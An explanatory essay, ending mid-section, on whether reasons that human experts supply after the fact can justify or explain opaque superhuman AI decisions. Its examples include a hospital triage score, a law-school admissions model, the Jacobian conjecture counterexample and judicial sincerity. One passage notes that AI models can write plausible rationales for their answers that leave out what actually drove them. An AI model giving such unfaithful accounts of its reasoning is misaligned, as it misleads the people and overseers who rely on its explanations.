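# Reasons that human experts supply for superhuman AI judgments after the fact

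## What it means to reconstruct a reason after the fact

A reconstructed reason is one that a person supplies for an AI system's output after seeing that output, without access to whatever produced it. People reconstruct reasons when a system judges something better than the best human experts but gives no reasons for its judgments. An expert can nearly always think of a reason, but the system may never have used it. This becomes an ethical and legal problem wherever someone has a duty to give reasons, meaning a moral or legal obligation to tell the person affected why a decision went as it did.

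Suppose a hospital has too little of a treatment for everyone who might benefit. It uses a system that predicts benefit more accurately than its specialists do. The system scores each patient between 0 and 1, and the hospital treats those who score 0.40 or more. One patient scores 0.31, with no reason attached. A specialist reads her record, notices that her kidneys work badly, and gives "poor kidney function" as the reason in the refusal letter. The specialist is right about her kidneys, but nobody at the hospital knows whether they affected her score.

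### Operative, justifying and reconstructed reasons

"The reason for the refusal" can mean a fact that counts in favour of refusing or what led to it, and these can be quite different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the ambiguity with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, but ministers may have voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

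A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. An operative reason is whatever in the input and the system produced the output. Philosophers usually contrast justifying reasons with "motivating" ones, the considerations that an agent takes to favour her act, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) applies "motivating" to algorithms. The word fits a scoring system awkwardly, since the system need not take any consideration to favour its output. In a closer example from *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. Her illness explains her absence, but it is not a consideration on which she acted. An operative reason explains a system's score of, say, 0.31 in roughly the same way.

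A stated reason is faithful if it matches the operative one. Whether a reason is faithful is independent of whether it justifies the judgment, so the specialist's three words could do both, either one alone, or neither.

| "Poor kidney function" is | What lowered the score | What poor kidneys do to the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and justifying | The kidney results | Patients gain less from it |
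| Faithful but not justifying | The kidney results, because doctors in the hospitals that supplied the training data gave kidney patients too small a dose | Nothing, at the proper dose |
| Justifying but not faithful | A pattern in the heart tracing | Patients gain less from it |
| Neither | A pattern in the heart tracing | Nothing; the specialist relied on an old belief that later trials refuted |

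The patient receives the same letter in every row. Medical knowledge, such as the results of a good trial in kidney patients, could settle the last column but not the middle one, which is about the system.

Both properties also come in degrees, which the table does not show. Suppose that healthy kidneys would have raised the patient's score from 0.31 to 0.34. Her kidneys then made some difference, but she would have missed the cut-off anyway, so a letter that mentions only her kidneys misleads her about why she was refused treatment. As for justification, a fact can favour an act and still be outweighed by other facts, as when a joke is funny but would embarrass someone in the room. Even a good reason for refusing this patient therefore does not show that the hospital was right to refuse her.

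The specialist refused the treatment because of the score, and found a reason in the patient's kidneys afterwards. If the same patient, with the same kidneys, had scored 0.45, he would have approved it. One could argue that his reason is the reason for the refusal because he signed the letter, whatever went on inside the system, but that argument has force only in a hospital where specialists do overrule the system on grounds like the state of a patient's kidneys.

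### What reconstruction resembles

If the specialist had examined the record before seeing any score, and predicted little benefit because of the kidneys, he would have given a second opinion. His reason would have been part of his own judgment, which could have disagreed with the system's. After seeing 0.31, he is looking for something that fits a low number, and a seriously ill person's record will usually contain something that does. If he had seen 0.62, he might have written about her strong heart. The reason given in a second opinion may not be faithful either, since people often lack direct access to what shaped their own judgments. But unlike a reconstruction, a second opinion is independent evidence about the patient.

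Explanations computed from the model differ because the software that produces them can query the model. Babic and colleagues describe two leading methods. LIME builds a simple linear model that gives the same answer as the complex one for a single patient, and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation. Because a linear model can't match the complex one for every patient, the next patient gets different weights. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It estimates how much each feature changes the prediction, averaged over the orders in which the features could be added.

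Suppose a typical patient scores 0.50 and this patient, who differs only in her kidney results and heart tracing, scores 0.31. If the kidney results enter the calculation first, the score drops to 0.44, and the heart tracing then lowers it to 0.31. If the heart tracing enters first, the score drops to 0.41, and the kidney results then lower it to 0.31. The kidney results account for a drop of 0.06 in one order and 0.10 in the other, which averages 0.08. The heart tracing accounts for 0.13 and 0.09, which averages 0.11. The two shares add up to the full drop of 0.19.

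The arithmetic is exact, but it gives only one way of dividing up the prediction and doesn't show how the model produced it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call explanations of this type "insincere-by-design" because they are not unique, arrive after the fact, and often miss the actual reasons. If that criticism is sound, it should apply more strongly to the specialist, who has not queried the model and has only a number and a record to go on.

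Many current AI systems will write a rationale for their own judgments on request, but a plausible rationale can leave out what drove the output. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is mainly about language models that explain human choices, though it also draws on work about how models explain their own answers. Some of that work found that a model's answer may be fixed before the model has written much of the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. Still, the written reasoning might have contributed to the answer, and researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes. The specialist's sentence could not have contributed to the AI's score, because the score existed before he started writing.

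### What "superhuman" changes

A senior doctor who supplies a reason for a junior's conclusion has normally checked that conclusion by forming a better judgment herself. A specialist cannot check a system this way if it predicts better than he does. Suppose both predict whether a patient will benefit, the system is right 90 times in 100 and the specialist 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26 patients in 100, and the system will be right about 18 of those 26, so a specialist who overruled it at every disagreement would do worse than one who always deferred to it.

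A specialist may still have good grounds for doubting a particular score, for instance if he discovers that the laboratory swapped two blood samples. But whether a low score puzzles him or makes sense to him is weak evidence of whether it is right. Later events will not help him much, because he cannot see how a patient would have responded to a treatment she never received. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparent systems let practitioners assess why a recommendation was made and decide whether to change their own minds. A specialist who has only a score cannot assess the reasons behind it.

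The other difficulty is vocabulary. The system may respond to a combination of forty blood values, each normal on its own, that no doctor has had reason to name. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that people who are told how a decision was made usually use intuition to judge whether its basis is acceptable, and that much of the value of machine learning lies in finding relationships that defy intuition. Go professionals met a version of this problem with Move 37, which startled them when the program AlphaGo played it in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. An expert who must explain a judgment in familiar concepts will give a familiar reason, even if the system's actual reason was not.

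The familiar reason may still have value. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) accepts that opaque models cannot be explained in the strict scientific sense, which requires every statement to be true. But he holds that people can understand such models through simplifications that are literally false, much as scientists use idealized models. "Poor kidney function" is a rough translation of the operative reason if the forty blood values mostly track a slow decline of the kidneys, but a substitute for that reason if they track something else. The specialist cannot tell from the record alone which is the case.

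### What a duty to give reasons is for

How much reconstruction matters depends on what reasons are supposed to do for the person who receives them. The literature calls this person, about whom someone else decides, the decision subject. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) note that decision subjects ask both how an outcome came about and why it is right.

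Courts have their own accounts of why decision-makers should give reasons. In 2017 the English Court of Appeal considered a case in which a council committee had approved a football stadium on protected land, against its planning officer's advice and without explanation. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) quotes Lord Justice Elias as saying that giving reasons improves decisions, builds public confidence, lets people consider whether a decision was lawful, and respects their interest in understanding it. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) adds that reasons help to show the parties that the decision-maker considered their arguments, and that writing them makes officials examine their own thinking more carefully.

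Philosophers put more weight on what the person can do with a reason. Vredenburgh grounds a right to explanation in "informed self-advocacy", which covers pressing one's interests on those in charge, planning around their rules and holding them to account for mistakes. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, start from the decider's side, with duties of consideration that opaque systems can lead decision-makers to violate. For the refused patient, these accounts come to five things:

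- **Understanding:** she learns why the hospital refused her.
- **Contesting:** she can judge whether to appeal, and on what ground.
- **Correcting:** she can point out an error in her record, or change what is in her power before she applies again.
- **Respect:** the hospital treats her as someone to whom it must answer.
- **Discipline:** the specialist has to think the decision through in order to write it down.

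A reconstructed reason serves some of these purposes better than others. A justification given late may still help the patient see that the refusal is defensible. A late reason is less able to discipline the decision, because the score had settled the matter before the specialist began to write. Contesting the refusal also becomes harder if the patient appeals against a reason that did not affect the score. *The culture of justification*, an article on administrative law, argues more generally that if the main purpose of reasons is to satisfy a reviewing court that a decision was reasonable, it may sometimes be acceptable for the court to supplement them afterward.

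There are four views of the specialist's letter, which differ on what the reason it gives is for. On the first, a good reason is enough, whoever finds it. Babic and colleagues support this view when they argue that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. On the second, only the reasons behind the decision count. Supporters of this view can cite the earlier article by Babic and Cohen, which objects that after-the-fact explanations often miss the actual reasons. On the third, the hospital owes its patients a reliable system but no reasons. This fits the argument in Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) that a right to an explanation is in most cases superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best means to its ends. On the fourth, "poor kidney function" is a hypothesis about the system that someone still has to test.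 This view applies to experts what Wang recommends for language models.

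## The view that a good reason suffices, whoever finds it

On this view, the hospital owes the refused patient a sound reason for the refusal, no matter who thought of it or when. If patients with kidneys like hers gain little from the treatment, and the hospital is right to give scarce doses to those who gain most, then the refusal is defensible and the letter gives her that reason. The system may have reached 0.31 from her heart tracing, but she needs to know whether the hospital was right to refuse her, not how the system reached its number.

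### From explanation to justification

Babic and colleagues begin their argument for this view with trust, since people often want AI explained so that they can decide whether to rely on it. Understanding is not necessary for trust. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, and they trust it because of the trials behind it and the agencies that reviewed them. Understanding is also not sufficient for trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent formula for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, so anyone who understood the formula would trust it less.

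On this view, whether a decision is acceptable depends on the reasons that support it, not on what moved the person who made it. In an American appeals court, the judge normally takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. If they are, his ruling stands, even if he is a former prosecutor who favours the police. Likewise, a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in a statute include wetlands may badly want to protect wetlands, but whether her reading is sound depends on matters such as whether wetlands connect to rivers and what the drafters intended. Babic and colleagues call the considerations that support a ruling "normative" reasons, another term for justifying reasons.

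The last step in the argument is that nobody can read off what produced a very complex model's output, but people can still find normative reasons for it by looking at the patients and thinking about what is fair. Babic and colleagues think that LIME and SHAP do not reveal what produced the output either. Since a justification is not meant to report what caused the output, giving it afterward does not weaken it.

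Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney transplant. To justify his place, someone would compare his need, his chance of a successful operation and the years he would gain with those of the other patients. This comparison can count against the algorithm's ranking. Suppose the queue holds 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health, and 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health. The algorithm puts every white patient first, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify that.

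In this form, the view requires much more than the words "poor kidney function". The hospital would also have to defend its policy of treating those who benefit most, and its placing of other people ahead of her. Babic and colleagues want humans to do this moral reasoning themselves, and add that a justification is worse the more it misleads.

The comparison with courts is imperfect because a trial judge has given reasons before the appeal begins, whereas nobody had given any for the 0.31 until the specialist wrote his letter. Babic and colleagues admit that reviewing an existing justification differs from being entitled to one in the first place. They also make an exception for bribes, which would count on appeal no matter how good the judge's stated reasons were. The red sports car seems to call for the same exception. If the hospital's system marked patients down for their cars, the specialist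 could still find a respectable medical reason for most refusals, and his letters would conceal the rule.

### Fairness, appeals and trust

Supporters of justification reply that the way to catch a hidden rule is to compare many decisions. Say the hospital refuses patients from one district when their kidney function falls below 60 per cent of normal, and patients from another only when it falls below 45 per cent. A reasonable doctor could defend either limit, so each letter looks sound by itself, but together the letters contradict each other. An explanation of how the model scored one patient would not reveal the unequal treatment, because it only shows up when patients are compared.

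This seems right about where to look, but the check works only if the letters are specific enough to conflict. "Poor kidney function", without a number, is compatible with both limits. A specialist who is free to cite kidneys for one patient and age for the next might never contradict himself.

Transparency can also give a patient true information that is no use to her. Complex systems often rely on proxies, which are features that correlate with what matters but don't matter themselves. If a pattern in the heart tracing lowered her score, she could do little with that fact until somebody worked out what the pattern indicated. But a doctor's knowledge of how poor kidney function affects the treatment bears directly on whether she should have it.

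Supporters say a patient should win an appeal if the refusal was wrong on its merits, however the system reached its score. If a new blood test shows that her kidneys are healthy, the stated reason no longer holds, and the hospital must find another or treat her. This works only if the decision depends at least partly on the stated reason. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a manager who turns down a technical improvement for lack of budget, but is really worried about its effect on his own role. Lack of budget may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change his mind. The hospital would be acting like the manager if it kept refusing the patient after the new test because her recalculated score was still below 0.40.

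As for trust, the hope is that mistakes are harder to justify than correct decisions, because justifying a mistake requires a false fact or a faulty step that an expert could notice. Trying to write the letter would then expose some errors. This is plausible for gross errors, such as swapped blood samples, but much less plausible for a score that is merely too low, since the specialist can usually find a true fact to fit it.

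### What the system behaves as if it believed

A different defence draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it (the physical stance), rely on how its parts are meant to work (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett often used chess computers as an example. Predicting a computer's next move from the flow of electrons would be hopeless, but someone who assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can narrow twenty or thirty legal moves down to a few good ones.

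Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this to neural networks. He argues that an account of a network's "beliefs" and aims is often enough for judging its decisions, provided that the account is brief and lets people predict what the network will do in other cases. People accept such accounts from each other, and they don't need brain scans to understand why councillors banned tall buildings. In his clearest example, a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, because the wolves in its training images generally stood in snow. The explanation "It believes that snow means wolf" lets people predict which pictures the network will get wrong and shows that the classification was unjustified, even if it describes nothing inside the network.

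This is a stricter test of a reason than Babic and colleagues apply. "Poor kidney function" would pass only if patients with failing kidneys scored lower than otherwise similar patients with healthy ones, and the specialist has looked at only one patient. Zerilli also concedes that the approach fails when a system relies on a correlation that existing knowledge cannot explain, since a reviewer may then know the system's "reasons" and still be unable to assess them. I expect this to happen fairly often with a system that outperforms every specialist.

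Dennett also wrote about reasons that nobody has in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. A biologist can easily see the reason, which is that the foster parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo. Nothing in the chick's brain represents this reason, but natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way because they got more food. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". A biologist who states one is explaining part of why cuckoos behave as they do, rather than making excuses for them.

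Training could give an AI system rationales of this sort. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on past cases. If patients with poor kidneys gained less in those cases, training would favour any pattern that tracked kidney function, in the heart tracing or elsewhere. "Poor kidney function" might then be why the system works, although nothing in the system represents kidneys. The specialist's reason would be connected to the score by more than coincidence.

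But training favours whatever predicts the records. If those records come from hospitals that underdosed kidney patients, the underdosing explains the low scores, and the specialist cannot discover it from this patient's file.

### Evidence for the clinician's own decision

Hatherley and colleagues defend unfaithful explanations on more practical grounds. They discuss explanations that software computes for a model's outputs, and they accept the critics' point that these only approximate what the model did. But they argue that such an explanation can still give a clinician evidence to use in making her own decision.

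Supporters of this view mainly cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. When the radiologists also saw an overlay highlighting the areas that had most influenced the system, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black-box system alone. Experts who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

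One likely reason is that an overlay directs the radiologist to a part of the image where she can look for the lesion herself. What she sees there is evidence about the patient, whether or not the AI relied on it. The specialist's reason could likewise help a colleague who reads "poor kidney function" before countersigning, checks the kidneys, and decides the treatment is still worthwhile. It helps the specialist himself less, because he took it from a record he already had.

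Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that such explanations always help. They cite studies in which teams of people and AI did worse with explanations than without, and one in which the software produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. They recommend adding information about who built a system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. The favourable results also come from software with access to the model or its past outputs, so they offer only indirect support for reasons like the specialist's.

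### A counterexample in mathematics

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrived at a claim from what supports it. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach gave these their usual names, the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it accounted for the compounds they could make from benzene, and the daydream had no bearing on whether it was right.

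On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's AI model Claude Fable 5. Within days, Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* that nobody had yet disclosed how he had prompted the model or what its output looked like.

The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space near any point, so it is reversible locally. Keller's question was whether a second polynomial map can then always undo the first one everywhere. Alpöge's map takes three numbers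 x, y and z and, writing u for 1 + xy, returns these three:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and all higher ones, though it remains open in two. A patient reader can check all this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle.

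The calculation does not explain why such a map should exist. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Two days after the announcement, Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, set out to rebuild the map with as few apparent miracles as possible.

Terence Tao starts from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three different ways, depending on which of the three roots belongs to the linear factor. A map that takes a linear and a quadratic polynomial to their product can therefore give the same output for three different inputs. Near any one input, however, the product determines the factors. If the linear factor is t − 1 and a small change moves the cubic's roots to 1.01,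 2.02 and 2.99, the new linear factor must be t − 1.01, because the other roots are too far from 1. This works as long as the two factors share no root and something fixes their scale (otherwise one could double the linear factor and halve the quadratic without changing the product). The resulting map is reversible near every point but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

The multiplication map still has the wrong number of dimensions, because a linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them and their cubic product has four. Tao fixes the scale by setting the resultant, which is zero when the two factors share a root, equal to 1. That leaves four dimensions on each side. He then keeps only the products that satisfy one further linear equation, which leaves three. The allowed inputs form a curved set inside five-dimensional space, but a counterexample has to start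 from ordinary three-dimensional space. For one type of linear equation, a polynomial change of variables flattens the curved set completely. In the new variables, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes.

Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for the flattening, and he verifies it by direct computation. He needed only the formula, and each step of his argument is a claim about polynomials that others can check. The argument therefore doesn't depend on what happened inside Fable, or on the chatbot he used to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits the first geometric explanation to a comment that Andy Jiang posted one day after the announcement, and Jiang had also used AI to find it.

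There is more than one good reconstruction. In September, van den Essen (2026) reached essentially the same map by elementary algebra in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and it was not at all clear to him how Alpöge had found the example, except that he had used AI. Van den Essen started from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. He therefore took x + x²y + x³z, which is x times (1 + xy + x²z), as one component, chose the simplest form he could for the other two, and solved for their coefficients. He already knew the answer, and a former student had pointed out that one component of Alpöge's map factors in this way, so the "simplest" choices probably owed something to hindsight. Still, his algebra and Tao's geometry both show why the map works,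 even though Fable may have used neither.

A good reconstruction can lead to new results. Gao (2026) builds on a geometric explanation by the mathematician David Speyer in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. The construction gives counterexamples in every dimension above two, including maps in which arbitrarily many inputs share a typical output.

### Why a prognosis is harder to justify

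The main objection to applying this to the hospital is that nobody can check the 0.31 the way anyone can check Alpöge's map. Mathematicians knew that the map was a counterexample before they knew why, so Tao's explanation added understanding to a claim that was already secure. The hospital believes the 0.31 because the system has predicted well for other patients. Its evidence for the number is therefore largely about where the number came from, which we are supposed to ignore if we separate discovery from justification.

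Mathematics also limits what people can explain. If Fable had got a coefficient wrong, so that the determinant varied from place to place, no valid argument could have shown that the map was a counterexample to the conjecture. Even when the map is correct, an explanation can be visibly incomplete. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of the variables appear in the map but leaves their coefficients as an open problem. A specialist explaining a low score seldom gets stuck like this and could have explained a high score just as easily, so his success is little evidence that the low score is right.

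Supporters can answer that a justification has to show only that the refusal was reasonable given what the hospital knew, not that the prognosis was correct, and general medical claims can help to show this. In a hypothetical randomized trial, 50 of every 100 patients with poor kidneys recover with the treatment and 20 without it. Of every 100 with healthy kidneys, 75 recover with it and 20 without. "Patients with kidneys like yours gain less" is then a well-supported statement, whatever the system did. Nobody can say whether this patient would have been one of the 30 in 100 who recover because of the treatment, but that is true of most treatments, and doctors routinely justify decisions about them.

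I think this reply successfully defends the specialist's reason but only partly defends the refusal. The trial shows that poor kidney function counts against treatment, but not that it counts enough to refuse it. Another patient with the same kidney function may have scored 0.45 and received the treatment, so kidney function can't justify the different decisions. If anything does, it is some finer distinction that the system drew and the specialist cannot. A system that outperforms him gets much of its advantage from such distinctions.

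## The view that only the reasons behind the decision count

A patient who asks why the hospital refused to treat her is asking about a past decision. On this view, only the reason behind that decision answers her question. The specialist may be right that poor kidneys count against treatment, but when he gives them as the reason she was refused, he is telling her something that, for all he knows, is false.

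Babic and Cohen made a detailed case against after-the-fact explanations three years before Babic co-wrote the defence of justification. They mainly discuss software such as LIME, and argue that people can't use its explanations to decide what to do next, learn why a decision went as it did, or tell whether anyone deserves blame.

### What a false reason does to the person who receives it

To show how an after-the-fact explanation can fail to guide people, Babic and Cohen invent a law school that predicts applicants' performance from their undergraduate grades and their scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A simple formula misclassifies 9 of 150 applicants, and a small neural network misclassifies 6. Suppose the school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that roughly follows the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection.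 According to the line, an applicant with an LSAT score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network will reject her if her average is below 3.4. If she follows the explanation and spends a year raising her average from 2.9 to 3.1, she will be rejected again.

The school could draw a new line for each applicant, as LIME does. But each line would describe a different rule, and applicants who compared their letters would find that the school had applied none of them. The refused patient runs the same risk as the applicant. She may spend months on a strict diet to improve her kidneys, but this won't help her next score if the system doesn't use kidney function.

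*The Right to Explanation* reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to people's interest in informed self-advocacy. Vredenburgh argues that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who try to act on them. These people change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals, misrepresent their own values to those in charge, or fail to hold anyone to account. One of her cases is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs, and their colleagues could find nobody to explain why. Suppose an official had looked through a dismissed teacher's file and suggested "poor classroom discipline". The teacher might have collected testimonials about her discipline for her appeal, even though discipline was irrelevant to it.

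Vredenburgh thinks, however, that a true general account of the rules and the reasons for them is usually enough, and she does not ask for the full history of every decision. The Australian government once looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in weeks when they had no work. After campaigners publicized the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing how the government had handled their own files. Vredenburgh also accepts rules that only approximately describe a complicated process.

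On this view, the specialist's explanation can still be useful. If patients with poor kidneys generally score lower, the patient learns something about the system from hearing "poor kidney function", even if it had little effect on her own score. But he would need evidence from many patients to know that. He can truthfully say that the hospital treats people who score 0.40 or more, but that doesn't help her unless she knows what raises a score.

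Cordasco et al. object that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. They agree that people can only use an explanation to advocate for themselves if it tracks the truth and can be checked. But they argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when nobody can specify the criteria for a good decision in advance and deciders have to discover them. Predicting who will benefit from a treatment seems to be such a case, since nobody could have listed beforehand every pattern in the blood that matters. The objection shows that requiring true explanations may sacrifice too much accuracy, but not that false explanations are an acceptable substitute.

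The failure over blame concerns what people's reasons reveal about them. Babic and Cohen imagine a doctor who orders unnecessary tests to inflate the bill and happens to find a rare tumour. We can still blame him, although the patient is better off. Another doctor removes a growth because she has strong evidence of cancer. We can praise her care even though the growth turns out to be harmless. In both cases our judgment depends on why the doctor acted.

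Babic and Cohen think it can be appropriate to resent algorithms themselves, which many readers will doubt. The argument doesn't need that claim, because the patient can resent the hospital for relying on the system. If the system lowered her score because of the district she lives in, a letter attributing the refusal to her kidneys would lead her to accept a decision she had good reason to resent. A letter that cited her age could make her angry about a prejudice that had nothing to do with her score.

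### From software to specialists

"Insincere-by-design" is an odd description of software, which has no beliefs to misreport, and Babic and Cohen say they don't mean to treat it as a person. Their best illustration is a human one, in which a prisoner who has been refused parole asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency certificate in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason.

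The clerk's pattern is real, but there are others. Those who got parole may also have had good behaviour records or volunteered for a city clean-up. Records from other days would show that the judge often released people without certificates. The prisoner may study for an exam that won't affect his next hearing, and campaigners may attack the judge for a policy she doesn't have.

The specialist is in much the same position as the clerk, so the charge applies to him too. If anything, he has less evidence, because he looked at only one decision while the clerk compared several.

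The specialist does have medical knowledge, which the software lacks. If everyone who got parole that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, explanation software could have cited the T-shirt as the reason as readily as the certificate. A competent specialist would not put something so medically irrelevant in a letter. His reasons are therefore better justifications, but they are less likely to expose a bad system. A system may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the medical question, such as the make of the scanner. The software might identify the scanner as a factor, but the specialist would probably pass over it and cite something medical.

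One objection is that people are also poor judges of their own motives, yet we accept their reasons. Babic and Cohen agree that human judges deserve some leeway, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They would not extend that leeway to algorithms, since designers can build interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. That argument is inadequate for a system that nobody can make interpretable without losing accuracy, whose operative reasons may be as inaccessible as a judge's hidden motives. But the hospital chose to use the system, so it cannot excuse itself by citing an inability that it brought on itself.

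In any case, the leeway is for people who report imperfectly on their own minds. It doesn't cover the specialist, who is reporting on a system whose workings he knows he has not seen. He can avoid the error by admitting that he hasn't seen them. Babic and Cohen suggest that the clerk could honestly say that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, but that her decision is defensible on several grounds, including the missing certificate. The hospital could likewise write that the system gave the patient a low score for unknown reasons, and that people with kidneys like hers generally gain less from the treatment.

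A letter like this would deceive nobody, and it is compatible with the view that a good reason is enough. But it would give the patient little help with an appeal or a new application, because she still wouldn't know what would have to change.

### Whether the specialist is sincere

American legal scholars have argued for decades about whether judges must believe the reasons in their opinions. David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) defended a strong presumption of candour. According to Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Shapiro argued partly on the practical grounds that candour limits what judges can do with their power and gives the public more reason to trust them. Critics have answered that judges sometimes need to compromise to reach a joint opinion, or to keep quiet about painful choices between values.

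Shapiro considered a judge candid if he gives enough information to avoid knowingly misleading others about the decision, even if he does not disclose everything. Schwartzman defends a weaker duty of sincerity. A judge must publish at least one reason he believes is sufficient to justify the decision, and must not present as his own any reason he believes is insufficient.

To see how weak this duty is, suppose a judge believes that either of two legal grounds would be enough to decide a case. He prefers one because it would extend the law in a direction he likes, but his two colleagues think that ground is mistaken. So he bases his opinion on the other ground and doesn't mention the one he prefers. Schwartzman considers him sincere because he believes the published ground is sufficient, even though he liked the other one more.

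The specialist's letter fails this test, even though the test does not require faithfulness. Sincerity in this sense requires him to believe that the reason he gives justifies the refusal, whatever caused the score. He doesn't believe that poor kidney function is sufficient, since he would have approved the same patient with a score of 0.45. He would pass if the hospital refused everyone with kidneys like hers, or if his letter gave the low score as part of the reason.

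The letter fails Shapiro's test as well, even if every sentence in it is true. Schwartzman retells a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them. His answer was true, but he misled them on purpose. "Your kidney function is poor, and such patients gain less from this treatment" may also be true, but any reader of a refusal letter will take it as the reason for the refusal, and the specialist knows that.

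The philosopher Martin Golding objected that a decision is justified if the reasoning is good, whether or not the judge believes it. Schwartzman accepts that reasons can justify a decision even if the judge doesn't believe them. But he replies that people are more likely to give adequate reasons when they believe them to be adequate, and that the public cannot examine the real grounds of a decision if judges conceal them. He also cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg's account of her time on a federal appeals court in Washington. The court offered parties a prompt decision if they gave up their right to a written opinion, and in nearly five years she never saw anyone accept. This is good evidence that litigants want reasons, but it doesn't show that they want to know what actually led the judge to the ruling.

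Some lawyers are more lenient about reasons that did not drive the decision. In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Mathilde Cohen asked when legal decision-makers may lie. According to Babic and Cohen, she separates sincerity about what moved the decider from sincerity about what justifies the decision, and thinks the law rarely requires the former. Gillian Hadfield has applied a similar idea to AI. If a bank's algorithm rejects a borrower for unknown reasons, she would let the bank cite any legitimate ground that fits the facts, such as a low credit score.

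Babic and Cohen answer with an example from dating. A woman tells her date that he is wonderful, but that she doesn't go out with men under six feet. A month later he learns that she is seeing someone five foot eight. She explains that height is an acceptable reason for turning someone down, though it was not her reason. He would hardly think she had been sincere. The example shows that people who ask for a reason ordinarily expect the actual one, but it may not settle what institutions owe. The man has no claim to a second date, so he has little interest in a justification, whereas a patient may have a claim to treatment and a strong interest in knowing whether the refusal was defensible.

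A better example for institutions is a judge who gives Black defendants long sentences because he is racist, but always cites their lack of remorse. He never cites it against white defendants. Lack of remorse may be a legitimate ground for a longer sentence, and each Black defendant may in fact be unremorseful. Each receives an acceptable reason that hides the unacceptable one, and an appeal about remorse would not address the racism.

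Even Mathilde Cohen's lenient standard requires the specialist to believe that the reason he cites justifies the refusal. His letter leaves out the reason he most clearly believes is sufficient, which is that a system with a good record gave the patient a low score.

### Whether anyone did the reasoning

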